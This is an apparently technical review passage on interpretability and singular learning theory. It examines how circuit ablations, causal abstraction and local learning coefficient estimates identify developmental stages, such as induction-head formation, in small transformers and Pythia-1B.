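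Ablations gave firmer support. On the name task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, removing selected components in early layers of the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%, so the converted model does depend on those early layers.

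It is unclear whether the dependence is new, because Kong and colleagues report the Countdown ablation only for the converted model. A connection that ranked 1,500th before conversion and 500th after it would appear only in the second list, even though it had an effect all along. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that the conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way the model produces text all at once. Their results are good evidence that the balance among routes changed greatly on some tasks, but they do not distinguish new routes from ones that were previously weak.

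### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

A more basic objection to any claim that a circuit changed is that one network can fit many circuit descriptions. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each allowed 535.8 different readings of its units as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network, including some for each algorithm. In a wider set of small networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation. If one checkpoint allows so many descriptions, a researcher could choose different ones before and after a boundary and report a change in the network when only the description had changed.

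One reply is to define "the same algorithm" exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as systems of causes and effects, and compares how they respond to the same interventions. For example, a task might present two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If a researcher replaces the result for the first pair with the result from an input whose first pair doesn't match, the algorithm's answer becomes "true". If the network follows the algorithm, replacing the corresponding activations with those from the other input should also change its answer to "true". The interchange intervention accuracy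 is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

This definition does not make the description unique, since Méloux and colleagues used the same score to find their 159 matches. The researcher must also decide which activations correspond to which step of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated. A verdict of "same algorithm" therefore holds only relative to a limit on the correspondence, such as requiring it to be linear.

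For stage boundaries, a better reply is that researchers can compare two checkpoints without a unique description of either. They can choose one route in advance and measure its effect at both, as Prakash and colleagues did with their 72 heads. Copying lowers the loss of model S by 1.70 nats, and that is a property of S no matter how many other circuits would reproduce its predictions.

There is evidence that circuits with different connections often do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Even repeated extractions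 under the same conditions gave different circuits.

They also used a task much like the table-and-copy example to check that their tests could detect a real difference. Small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized token table after another. In six trained models, ablations showed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the circuit comparison found both structural and functional differences. Low overlap between circuits, such as Kong and colleagues found, therefore isn't enough to show a new mechanism unless the circuits also fail to substitute for each other.

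Such substitution does not always work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative circuits are more common when a model is unsure of its answer. This complicates comparisons across a boundary, because a network is usually less sure of the answers it is about to learn, so the early checkpoint may have the least definite circuit.

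### How weak a route can be and still count

Training starts from random weights, almost none of which are exactly zero, so every route the architecture allows exists from the first step and has some effect on the output. If g in model N were 0.0001 instead of 0, removing the copying route would raise the loss by 0.0016 nats. A researcher could measure that, since the same network gives the same result on the same input each time, apart from tiny rounding errors. If this objection is right, every stage boundary marks the strengthening of a computation that already existed.

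Most faint routes in a random network are not faint versions of the later computation. An untrained head mixes information from other positions, but its output has no particular connection with the token it should copy. One of Dahiya and Blondin's experiments can distinguish copying from this kind of random mixing. They changed the name that the copying heads read at its first mention and left the rest of the processing alone. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name. A random route's output would also change with its input, but it would have no tendency to favour that name. A second check is to compare the effect with that of random parts, as Prakash and colleagues did.

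The result also depends on how flexible the test is. Sutter and colleagues found that language models with random weights reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task if the mapping between network and algorithm is complicated enough. With such a test, every computation would seem to be present from the start of training. They also found that a perfect match requires a less complicated mapping as training proceeds, which suggests that training makes the computation easier to identify, even where a flexible enough method could always find it.

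A cutoff is still necessary. Geiger and colleagues include one in their definition of approximate abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a description of a network if its score exceeds a value the researcher states. For a stage boundary, researchers could apply a cutoff to the effect of ablation before the boundary as a share of the effect after it. That share is 39% in model S and 0.06% in N with g at 0.0001, so with any cutoff from 1% to 30%, they would classify the computation in S as stronger and the one in N as new.

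The unit of measurement can matter as much as the cutoff. The 39% for model S is measured in loss. Measured in probability, copying added 0.0445 before the boundary and 0.73 after it, so the earlier effect was 6% of the later one. With a cutoff of 10%, the same route would count as old by loss and new by probability. The measures differ because the loss is logarithmic, which gives great weight to small improvements in the probability of a very unlikely answer.

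## What the local learning coefficient registers

To use ablation or patching, a researcher must already suspect a particular route to test. A researcher can estimate the LLC without such a guess, given a checkpoint and some training data, and a curve of estimates over training gives stage boundaries almost automatically. Interpreting those boundaries requires knowing what changes the estimates, and the exact LLC and its usual estimate behave differently when an existing route gets stronger.

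### Measuring constraint by volume

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and a loss of w². The loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2). The exponent, 1/2, is the local learning coefficient (LLC). With a loss of 100w², the range is ten times narrower at every ε, but the exponent is still 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the range does not shrink as ε decreases, and the LLC is 0.

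With many weights, volume replaces length. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, where w* is a local minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If each of d weights raises the loss quadratically and independently, λ is d/2. λ is lower when weights can compensate for each other. A loss of (u + v)² depends on two weights, but an opposite change in v cancels any change in u and leaves the loss the same, so the low-loss region is a strip and the LLC is 1/2.

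The example with 100w² shows that steepness affects c but not λ, which is the property that matters most for stage boundaries. As Hoogland and colleagues put it, the LLC does not measure curvature. Strengthening a route usually makes the loss steeper in directions that already affected it, so there is reason to expect the exact LLC to stay the same.

### Estimating it by sampling

Mathematicians know the exact LLC for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises. The usual estimator is

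λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

where n is the number of data samples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The disturbed weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. Move all the weights slightly downhill on the loss of a random batch of data, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
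3. Repeat this many times and average the loss along the way.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

If many directions are free, the noise can push the weights a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate comes out low. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, the statistical theory behind the LLC, proved that the estimator becomes accurate on average as n grows, if β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n and certain technical conditions hold. The proof assumes exact sampling around a minimum, and nobody has proved that SGLD samples correctly from loss landscapes as irregular as those of neural networks.

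Checkpoints in the middle of training are usually not minima, and this can make the estimate negative. For example, with a loss of ½(w − 0.5)², a checkpoint at w* = 0, nβ = 10 and a pull towards w* of strength 1, the samples gather near 0.45. The loss there is lower than at the checkpoint, and the estimate is −0.79. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates throughout training, but they call the theoretical explanation for this an open problem.

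The results also depend on the sampler's settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common tuning method of plotting the estimate against step size and looking for a range where it stays flat. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimator, the right step size varied between models and between regions of the same model's weights. This is a problem for curves over training, which usually use one setting for very different checkpoints. A badly chosen step size can also let the sampler escape to a different solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) recorded sampling runs in small networks that dropped into one with lower loss.

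Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025, *From Global to Local*) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, whose exact LLC is known. Every sampler could reach the correct value on average at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. A variant that adapts the step for each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by LLC, and ranking matters more than absolute values for tracking changes. In a four-layer transformer, plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves, and with too large a step it could return plausible but wrong values without any warning sign.

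### The plateau rule

Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC estimates to locate stage boundaries. They fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a standard method for noisy data. They then compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. They mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. Where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never reach exactly zero, so they accept a point whose slope is within a set tolerance of zero and closer to zero than at neighbouring points.

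The rule needs no human judgment once the settings are fixed, but the settings involve four choices:

- **Checkpoint spacing:** a plateau shorter than the gap between two checkpoints goes unseen.
- **Smoothing:** heavy smoothing can erase a short plateau, and light smoothing can turn noise into one.
- **Time axis:** an LLC that rises by 0.001 per step has a slope of 0.1 on the logarithmic axis at step 100 and a slope of 10 at step 10,000. A peak or trough is a boundary on either axis, but a slowdown may count on one and not on the other.
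- **Tolerance:** a looser tolerance admits more slowdowns as boundaries.

The early boundaries are fairly robust. Hoogland and colleagues trained their small language model with five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared in every run. In three of the runs the last stage split further, but the researchers drew no conclusion from this because the estimates are noisy that late in training.

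This rule places boundaries where the LLC momentarily stops changing. Whatever moved the LLC happened before or after the boundary, so a researcher who looks for a new circuit exactly there is looking at the moment of least change.

### Why plateaus might separate different solutions

The argument for the rule comes from Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability settles on the region of weights with the lowest free energy. Watanabe showed that, leaving out smaller terms, the free energy of a region around a solution is

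F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of samples seen, L is the solution's average loss and λ its LLC. A solution with low loss or a low LLC has an advantage, and the loss matters more as n grows.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC 10 higher. Their free energies are equal at about 9,100 samples. At 8,500 samples A is more probable by roughly 240 to 1, and at 10,000 samples B is more probable by roughly 2,700 to 1. The learner therefore stays with A for a long time and then moves to B within a short interval, so its LLC is flat, jumps, and is flat again. If training behaves like this, each plateau corresponds to one solution, and the stretch between two plateaus is the transition from one solution to another.

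Gradient descent moves a single set of weights downhill in small steps, so it cannot switch to a distant region just because that region has a lower free energy. The n in the formula is also the number of samples, not the training steps that a training curve runs over. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best-understood method for models of this kind and lists gradient descent as a separate one. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link between the two as an analogy. The best evidence for the link comes from small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. In these, Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switched rapidly between encoding schemes, and the estimated LLC jumped as they did.

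The analogy also doesn't explain some of the data. In the transitions that motivate the rule, the loss falls and the LLC rises, but in both transformers that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the LLC fell during some stages. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, though they say a full theory of those stages is missing.

### What strengthening does to the exact LLC

A linear network is one of the few cases where this can be checked exactly. With four inputs, four hidden units, four outputs and no nonlinearity, the network multiplies its input by a matrix W1 and then by W2, so its 32 weights compute a single 4 × 4 matrix, W2·W1. The rank of that product, from 0 to 4, is the number of independent directions that the network carries from input to output. The loss here measures the distance from the map that the network computes at its current weights, so those weights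 are a minimum.

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the coefficient for networks of this type in 2005, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes that their result covers every combination of widths and rank. The values for this network follow from two facts in Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). At rank R, the loss rises quadratically in R(8 − R) directions, each of which adds 1/2 to the coefficient. The unused part behaves like a smaller network of width d = 4 − R that always outputs zero, and it adds 3d²/8 if d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 if d is odd.

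| Rank of the learned map | From the directions in use | From the unused part | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The exact LLC in this calculation does not depend on the strength of the map, so a rank-1 map that becomes a hundred times stronger keeps an LLC of 7.

The last row is more surprising, because the network learns its fourth direction but the LLC stays at 8. At rank 3 the unused part is a single chain of two weights, u and v, whose product should be zero. The loss is (uv)², and the LLC at u = v = 0 is 1/2. After the network learns the direction with strength s, the loss is (uv − s)² and the LLC is still 1/2. Only the multiplicity changes, from 2 to 1, and the plateau rule ignores it. The simplified balance-scale network had the same chain, with uv as the effect of distance, so its LLC would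 be 1/2 both before and after it learned about distance, although an ablation would detect the difference.

The LLC can also change while the function stays the same. For each map, the table gives the lowest LLC among the weight settings that compute it. With every weight at zero, the network computes the zero map and has an LLC of 6. With W2 at zero and W1 invertible, it computes the same map, but each of the 16 weights in W2 affects the output on its own, and the LLC is 8. Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark partly on such differences, and found that samplers made different errors at different solutions. A step in an LLC curve could therefore come from weights drifting among settings that compute the same function.

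*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a minimal example showing that the LLC can stay the same while the effect of an ablation changes. A model outputs a number with mean sθ and unit variance, where θ is a trained weight equal to 1 and s is a fixed scale. The LLC is 1/2 for any s above zero, but setting θ to zero shifts the predictions by s²/2 nats, which is 0.5 if s is 1 and 4.5 if s is 3.

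### What strengthening does to the estimate

The estimate behaves differently because the sampler works at a finite temperature and with a pull of finite strength. Consider one direction in which the loss is ½μw², where μ is the curvature, and let γ be the strength of the pull. The sampled values of w have variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average loss is half of μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives this direction's contribution to the estimate:

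½ · x/(1 + x), where x = μ · nβ/γ

Here x is the curvature times a constant that depends only on the sampler's settings. When x is very large, the contribution is close to 1/2, the exact value. If x rises from 0.1 to 10, the contribution rises from 0.045 to 0.45, although the loss constrained this direction all along. A rise from 10 to 1,000 adds less than 0.05.

In the two-weight chain, with u and v equal, the curvature is 4s, so a route that grows from a strength of 0.1 to 10 makes x a hundred times larger. With suitable settings, this produces the same rise from 0.045 to 0.45. The effect adds up over many weak directions. A thousand of them with x at 0.01 contribute 4.95 in total, and doubling the curvature of each raises this to 9.80. On an LLC curve, that could look like the network acquiring about ten new constraints.

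The estimate is roughly proportional to the sum of all the curvatures when every x is small, and is half the number of constrained directions when every x is large. Real estimates lie between the two, and the theory of the exact LLC does not determine where. Hoogland and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature than the theoretically recommended one, setting nβ to m/log m for a batch of m samples instead of n/log n for the whole dataset. For their language model, m was 100, so nβ was about 22.

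Hoogland and colleagues checked whether curvature alone would give the same boundaries in their second transformer, which infers a linear rule from examples in its input. The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, showed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC had marked. From about step 20,000 to the end of the second stage, curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, so the LLC estimates were not simply following the steepest directions, which dominate the Hessian statistics. The comparison cannot show which set of boundaries is better, because it takes the LLC's boundaries as the standard. The case for the LLC's boundaries rests on the changes in behaviour and structure found alongside them.

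### Testing the LLC against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared this geometry with causal effects across all 154 checkpoints of the large language model Pythia-1B. The task was to complete nested brackets of four types, where the correct closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. The finished model is correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too, and among the four closing brackets it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

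Ji and colleagues found the circuit using only interventions, so that the geometry could not influence the choice. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which are blocks that process each position separately). Some components encode the tokens, others keep track of which brackets are open, and later ones read off the required type and write the answer. As a check, they removed the part of the activations that records the open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at around 60%.

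They then perturbed one component at a time and defined the loss as the distance between the perturbed model's predictions and the checkpoint's own. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss, which isn't true of a training loss. The second derivatives of this loss form the Fisher information matrix, which they used to compute the two extremes of the estimate. One extreme, the Fisher trace, is the sum of the curvatures. The other, the count, is the sum of ½ · x/(1 + x) with the sampling constant set to a million, so that even directions with very little curvature contribute almost the full 1/2.

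For each component, they correlated the change in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in the effect of switching the component off. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the count, they also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

| Median correlation of changes with ablation effect | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others |
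|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

A component's trace follows its causal effect over training, and the correlation is positive for 97% of the components. Much of this correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's trace with the typical ablation effect across the model, the correlation was 0.50, almost as high as with the component's own effect. They also swapped groups of weights between checkpoints and found that a component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the changes in its trace. Earlier and later parts of the network accounted for the rest.

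The count is more specific to each component, correlating at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the typical one. But it barely tracks the components that do the task. Ji and colleagues argue, much as the linear network would suggest, that a circuit component gains influence by growing along directions the loss already constrains, which raises the trace but not the count. If so, a count near the exact LLC would miss most of the strengthening in a working circuit, while an estimate closer to the trace would show it.

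The figure of 0.09 cannot show that the count jumps when a computation is new. It measures only what the count adds to the trace, and it covers the whole of training, so it does not separate a component's first taking up its role from its later growth. The count also has no natural cutoff, because curvatures in Pythia-1B run continuously down to tiny values. Each tenfold increase in the sampling constant brought in more directions, and the total never levelled off.

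Like ablating parts one at a time, the Fisher trace misses the importance of parts that can substitute for each other, such as the eight heads of the first layer. Changes in the sum of these heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

### Their criticism of the standard sampler

Ji and colleagues computed the trace and the count directly because they did not trust SGLD at this scale. They ran it on five single components of Pythia-1B and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two runs each. With the standard settings of a widely used library, SGLD typically moved the weights by about three to seven times their average size. None of the 48 runs ended close enough to the checkpoint to preserve its predictions, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions. Holding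 the weights in place needed a pull about 7,000 times the standard strength, and with a pull that strong the loss no longer affected where the samples went.

They had also used gentler settings for a sweep over all 154 checkpoints, and there the noise dominated completely. At the last checkpoint, the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 nats to 10.6 during sampling, and to 11.6 when they removed the loss from the sampler. If the disturbed model is about equally bad at every checkpoint, the estimate is a constant minus the ordinary loss. Across the checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The resemblance is weaker after step 2,000, but boundaries drawn on the early part of the estimate's curve would largely be inflections in the loss.

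This criticism does not necessarily apply to smaller networks. An upside-down loss curve cannot explain why the LLC of Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer fell while its performance on typical inputs kept improving. Hitchcock and Hoogland also show that samplers can recover the correct values in linear networks a tenth the size of Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues' evidence is strong for the model and settings they tested, and it is a good reason to check how far the sampler moved the weights when interpreting any LLC curve.

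They acknowledge that they studied one model on one artificial task, with one main batch of inputs and one choice of units for the weights. A second batch reproduced the results for the trace in a subset of components. At the last checkpoint, a carefully controlled LLC estimate ranked the components much as ablation did on the artificial brackets, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text. The ordinary-text test had only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for ordinary text. The two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when they disturbed every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to its typical size.

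## A small language model from bigrams to induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a small language model into five stages. The model has 3.4 million weights, about 300 times fewer than Pythia-1B, and consists of two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLPs and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues had already found induction circuits in networks of this type, so Hoogland's team knew which circuit to look for. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text and saved its weights every ten steps.

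| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None that they could identify |

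More than half of the total fall in loss came in the first 900 steps, and about an eighth came in the two stages in which the induction circuit formed. The loss fell nearly twice as much in LM5 as in LM3, and the LLC changed slightly more, but of the two only LM3 has an interpretation. The size of a change in the loss or the LLC is therefore a poor guide to whether anything recognizable happened inside the network.

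Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the stages mainly with seven measures. Only one intervenes in the network, by removing its information about position. The other six describe the model's outputs, weights or attention patterns, so they show what changed at about the same time as the LLC but not whether the predictions depended on those changes.

### Position starts to matter at step 900

The bigram score measures how closely the model's predictions match bigram statistics. For each current token, it is the cross-entropy −Σ q log p, where q is the fraction of the time each token followed the current one in the training data and p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 80% of the time and "H" follows it 20% of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities scores 0.50, the lowest possible value. A model that gives "Obama" 0.6 and "H" 0.2, and spreads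 the rest over other tokens, scores 0.73. Averaged over 5,000 positions in the text, the score reached its minimum near step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

The score then got worse, as expected once a model starts to use earlier tokens as well. The model most resembled a bigram table when the score was at its minimum. Its bigram predictions had been improving since the start of training, so they were not new at step 900. Hoogland and colleagues also suspect that the small vocabulary made this plateau more prominent, since each pair of tokens is rarer in a larger vocabulary.

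The role of position did change at step 900. The model gets its information about token order from the positional embedding, a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions in the context. In this design the vectors feed only into the heads' queries and keys, so they affect which tokens a head attends to but not directly what it copies. Hoogland and colleagues set all the vectors to zero, without retraining, and measured the loss at 13 positions between the 1st and the 1,000th. Until about step 900, removing the positional information hardly changed the loss at any of them. After that, it made the loss clearly higher.

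This is the best evidence in the study for a new computation at a stage boundary, because the same intervention had a negligible effect on one side and a clear effect on the other. Zeroing can exaggerate the damage after a boundary, but that doesn't explain why the effect was negligible before it. The model is also unlikely to have had a hidden substitute for the positional embedding, which is its only direct source of information about order. However, the test removes every use of position at once, so it doesn't show whether one head or many began to depend on order.

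A one-layer model trained on the same data gives a partial check. In both models, the bigram score was lowest at step 900, and the positional embedding began to matter at the same checkpoint. But the plateaus in their LLC curves did not match. The one-layer model's curve had already levelled off near step 400 and then fell until step 900, so the plateau rule gave an extra boundary, with no reported change in computation.

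### How the induction circuit came together

During LM2 the model learned common n-grams of three and four tokens. To measure this, Hoogland and colleagues took the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, whose longer entries are frequent strings of text, and split the entries into tokens from their own smaller vocabulary. They kept the first 1,000 sequences of each length, such as "L", "in", "ux". The n-gram score is the average loss on the nth token of ordinary text divided by the average loss on the last token of these sequences. If the average loss is 5 nats on the third token of ordinary text and 2.5 on the third token of the common sequences, the score is 2. They used a ratio because a model that gets better at using context in general would lower both losses.

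Predicting "ux" requires knowing that "L" came directly before "in", so the timing fits the positional ablation. However, the n-gram score measures only the prediction and would be the same whichever heads produced it.

The induction circuit also began to take shape in LM2, according to the K-composition score. This score measures how far the keys of a second-layer head depend on what a first-layer head writes. Let B be the matrix that turns a first-layer head's input into its output, and let A be the matrix that determines which queries match which keys in a second-layer head. The score is

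‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero if the second head's keys ignore everything the first head writes. Two heads with unrelated random weights would score about 0.06 in this network, which is 1 divided by the square root of 256, the length of its residual stream vectors. "Beginning to compose" therefore means a rise from a low starting value, and no sharp line separates a connection from its absence.

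Near the start of LM2, the two heads that later became induction heads began to compose with several first-layer heads. In later stages, they kept their connections to the two future previous-token heads, while their composition scores with other first-layer heads dropped. Training seems to have formed the circuit by gradually narrowing a wider set of connections.

These connections formed before the outputs changed measurably, although previous-token attention was already rising in some first-layer heads during LM2. The more important limit is that the score depends only on the weights, so it shows that the second head could read the first head's output, but that output might still carry nothing useful. Model N in the made-up example was similar, since its copying route was ready while its weight g was still zero. Switching the heads off midway through LM2 and measuring the loss on repeated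 sequences would show whether copying already had a faint effect.

Two attention scores show when the next steps occurred. The previous-token score is the average attention a head puts on the token just before the current one. It rose throughout LM3 and LM4 for the two relevant first-layer heads. For the prefix-matching score, the researchers generated 10,000 sequences of 128 mostly random tokens, in which some token A appears once in each half and another token B follows the first A. An induction head at the second A should attend to B. The published definition instead uses attention to the first A, but this is probably a slip, since later work on the same heads identifies them by their attention to B. The prefix-matching score rose during LM4 for two second-layer heads.

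The in-context learning score fell at the same time. This score is the gain from context that Olsson and colleagues measured, with the sign reversed, so a lower score means a larger gain. A model could also lower its score by getting worse at the 50th token, so the score is a poor measure of overall performance. Each training step used about 100,000 tokens, so LM4 ran from roughly 0.9 billion to 1.7 billion tokens into training. The corresponding window in the models of Olsson and colleagues came later.

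Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, supplied the missing interventions by switching off each of the same model's 16 heads in turn throughout training, using zero, mean and resampling ablation. Removing the previous-token heads did increasing damage during LM4. These heads were already attending more to the previous token in LM3, but the model came to rely on them mainly once the induction heads could use their output. Removing one of the induction heads also did increasing damage during LM4, while the results for the other were less clear.

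The boundary at step 6,500 therefore has little support as the start of a new computation. Attention patterns were changing there, but the connections had formed earlier and the effect on predictions came mostly after step 8,500. The boundary at 8,500 is a better candidate, because before LM4 the second-layer heads did not yet attend to the token after an earlier match, and the gain from long contexts had not yet appeared. The evidence is incomplete because neither study reports an ablation on repeated sequences just before the boundary. The ablations also do not address the objection that such a rise may be the steep part of a smooth curve.

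### The LLC of a single head

Wang and colleagues also estimated an LLC for each head by letting the sampler move only that head's weights, about 33,000 of them. They could compute the loss on ordinary text or on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

Their interpretation of the LLC follows from the volume formula. If the allowed excess loss ε is cut in half, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ. An LLC of λ therefore means that it takes about λ more bits to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large. On this interpretation, a head that has memorized many sequences should have a higher LLC than one that follows a simple rule. The second-layer heads fitted this expectation at the end of training. Heads that copy by induction or match brackets had low LLCs. Among the multigram heads, which predict common sequences whose tokens may be separated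 by others, those with higher LLCs had memorized more sequences.

To decide what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with the average output and collected the 1,000 tokens in a large sample whose loss rose most. They sorted these tokens by pattern, partly automatically and partly by hand. At the end of training, the model had two previous-token heads, two induction heads, eleven multigram heads, and one head that attends almost entirely to the current token.

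Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves over training. When the researchers sorted the second-layer curves into two groups with four different algorithms, the two induction heads consistently separated from the other six. The first-layer heads separated less clearly. With two groups, one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The groupings held in three further training runs with a few mistakes, such as a previous-token head that was grouped with the current-token heads.

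The labels describe what the heads did at step 50,000, which limits what the curves can show about earlier stages. For example, the curve labelled "previous-token head" begins thousands of steps before that head attended mainly to the previous token. The clustering is good evidence that heads with the same final role develop alike, but it is no evidence that they had that role throughout training.

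The LLC on code separated the two induction heads, which had nearly identical values on ordinary text. These are heads 1:6 and 1:7, the last two in the second layer (numbering starts from zero). Head 1:6 had the higher value on code, and removing it hurt predictions most on tokens that tended to involve punctuation and special characters. Its LLC on code also peaked several thousand steps after that of 1:7. Ablation confirmed the delay. When either head was removed, the remaining fall in the in-context learning score came when the other head's LLC on code peaked.

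LM4 therefore contains two arrivals, which the plateau rule combined into one stage. Not every run has both, since two of the four runs that Wang and colleagues compared formed only one induction head and one previous-token head.

The single-head curves may also help explain why the whole model's LLC fell by 1.6 in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they leave the question open. The fall does not by itself indicate an induction circuit, because the LLC also fell in the one-layer model, which cannot form one. In both models, the LLC fell shortly before a bump in the loss. In all the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2, so the fall in LM3 may come from a change in how the model stores common sequences.

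Hoogland and colleagues found the LM3 stage in all five of their runs, but it is missing from some of the runs that Wang and colleagues trained with the same settings. The fall also came earlier on several kinds of text, between steps 5,500 and 8,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a slightly different sampler setting. If a sampler setting can move the boundary by a thousand steps and a new random seed can remove the stage, the boundary is weak evidence of when the previous-token heads formed.

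Hoogland and colleagues treat the match between LLC stages and computations as suggestive and leave establishing a causal link to future work. A revised preprint of their paper had "Drives" in its title where the version published in 2025 has "and".

### Brackets and the multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues studied a second circuit using a trained one-layer transformer, which can predict simple multigrams but can't coordinate heads in different layers. They defined a new loss as the distance between the two-layer model's predictions and those of the one-layer model, and estimated each head's LLC on it. These estimates stayed close to the ordinary ones early in training and diverged from them around LM3. During LM3, the new estimates began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and to rise for the second-layer heads. The second-layer estimates also began to fall in LM5, but much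 less. The researchers interpreted the first-layer decline as those heads losing information about simple sequences. This is only an interpretation, because an LLC estimate can change for reasons unrelated to function, but it helped them decide where to look.

The researchers concentrated on brackets, counting quotation marks as brackets too. Head 1:5 specializes in closing them. At the end of training, 98% of the tokens whose prediction suffered most from its removal fitted a bracket pattern. Head 0:7, in the first layer, was involved with similar tokens. Automatic sorting recognized only 23% of its cases, but the researchers judged many of the others by hand to be bracket-like. Head 1:5 attends mainly to the matching opening bracket, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely.

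Two layers could naturally cooperate on nested brackets. In "(a (b) c", a head that looks for an open bracket has to distinguish the first bracket, which is still open, from the second, which has been closed. A first-layer head could supply that information.

Path patching tested the connection in three steps:

1. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all five first-layer multigram heads with their averages and recorded what head 1:5 then produced.
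2. They ran the model again without any changes, except that they inserted this altered output of 1:5.
3. They measured the loss on closing brackets in artificial sentences.

Any increase in loss had to come through the path from the five first-layer heads into 1:5, because every other path carried its normal signal.

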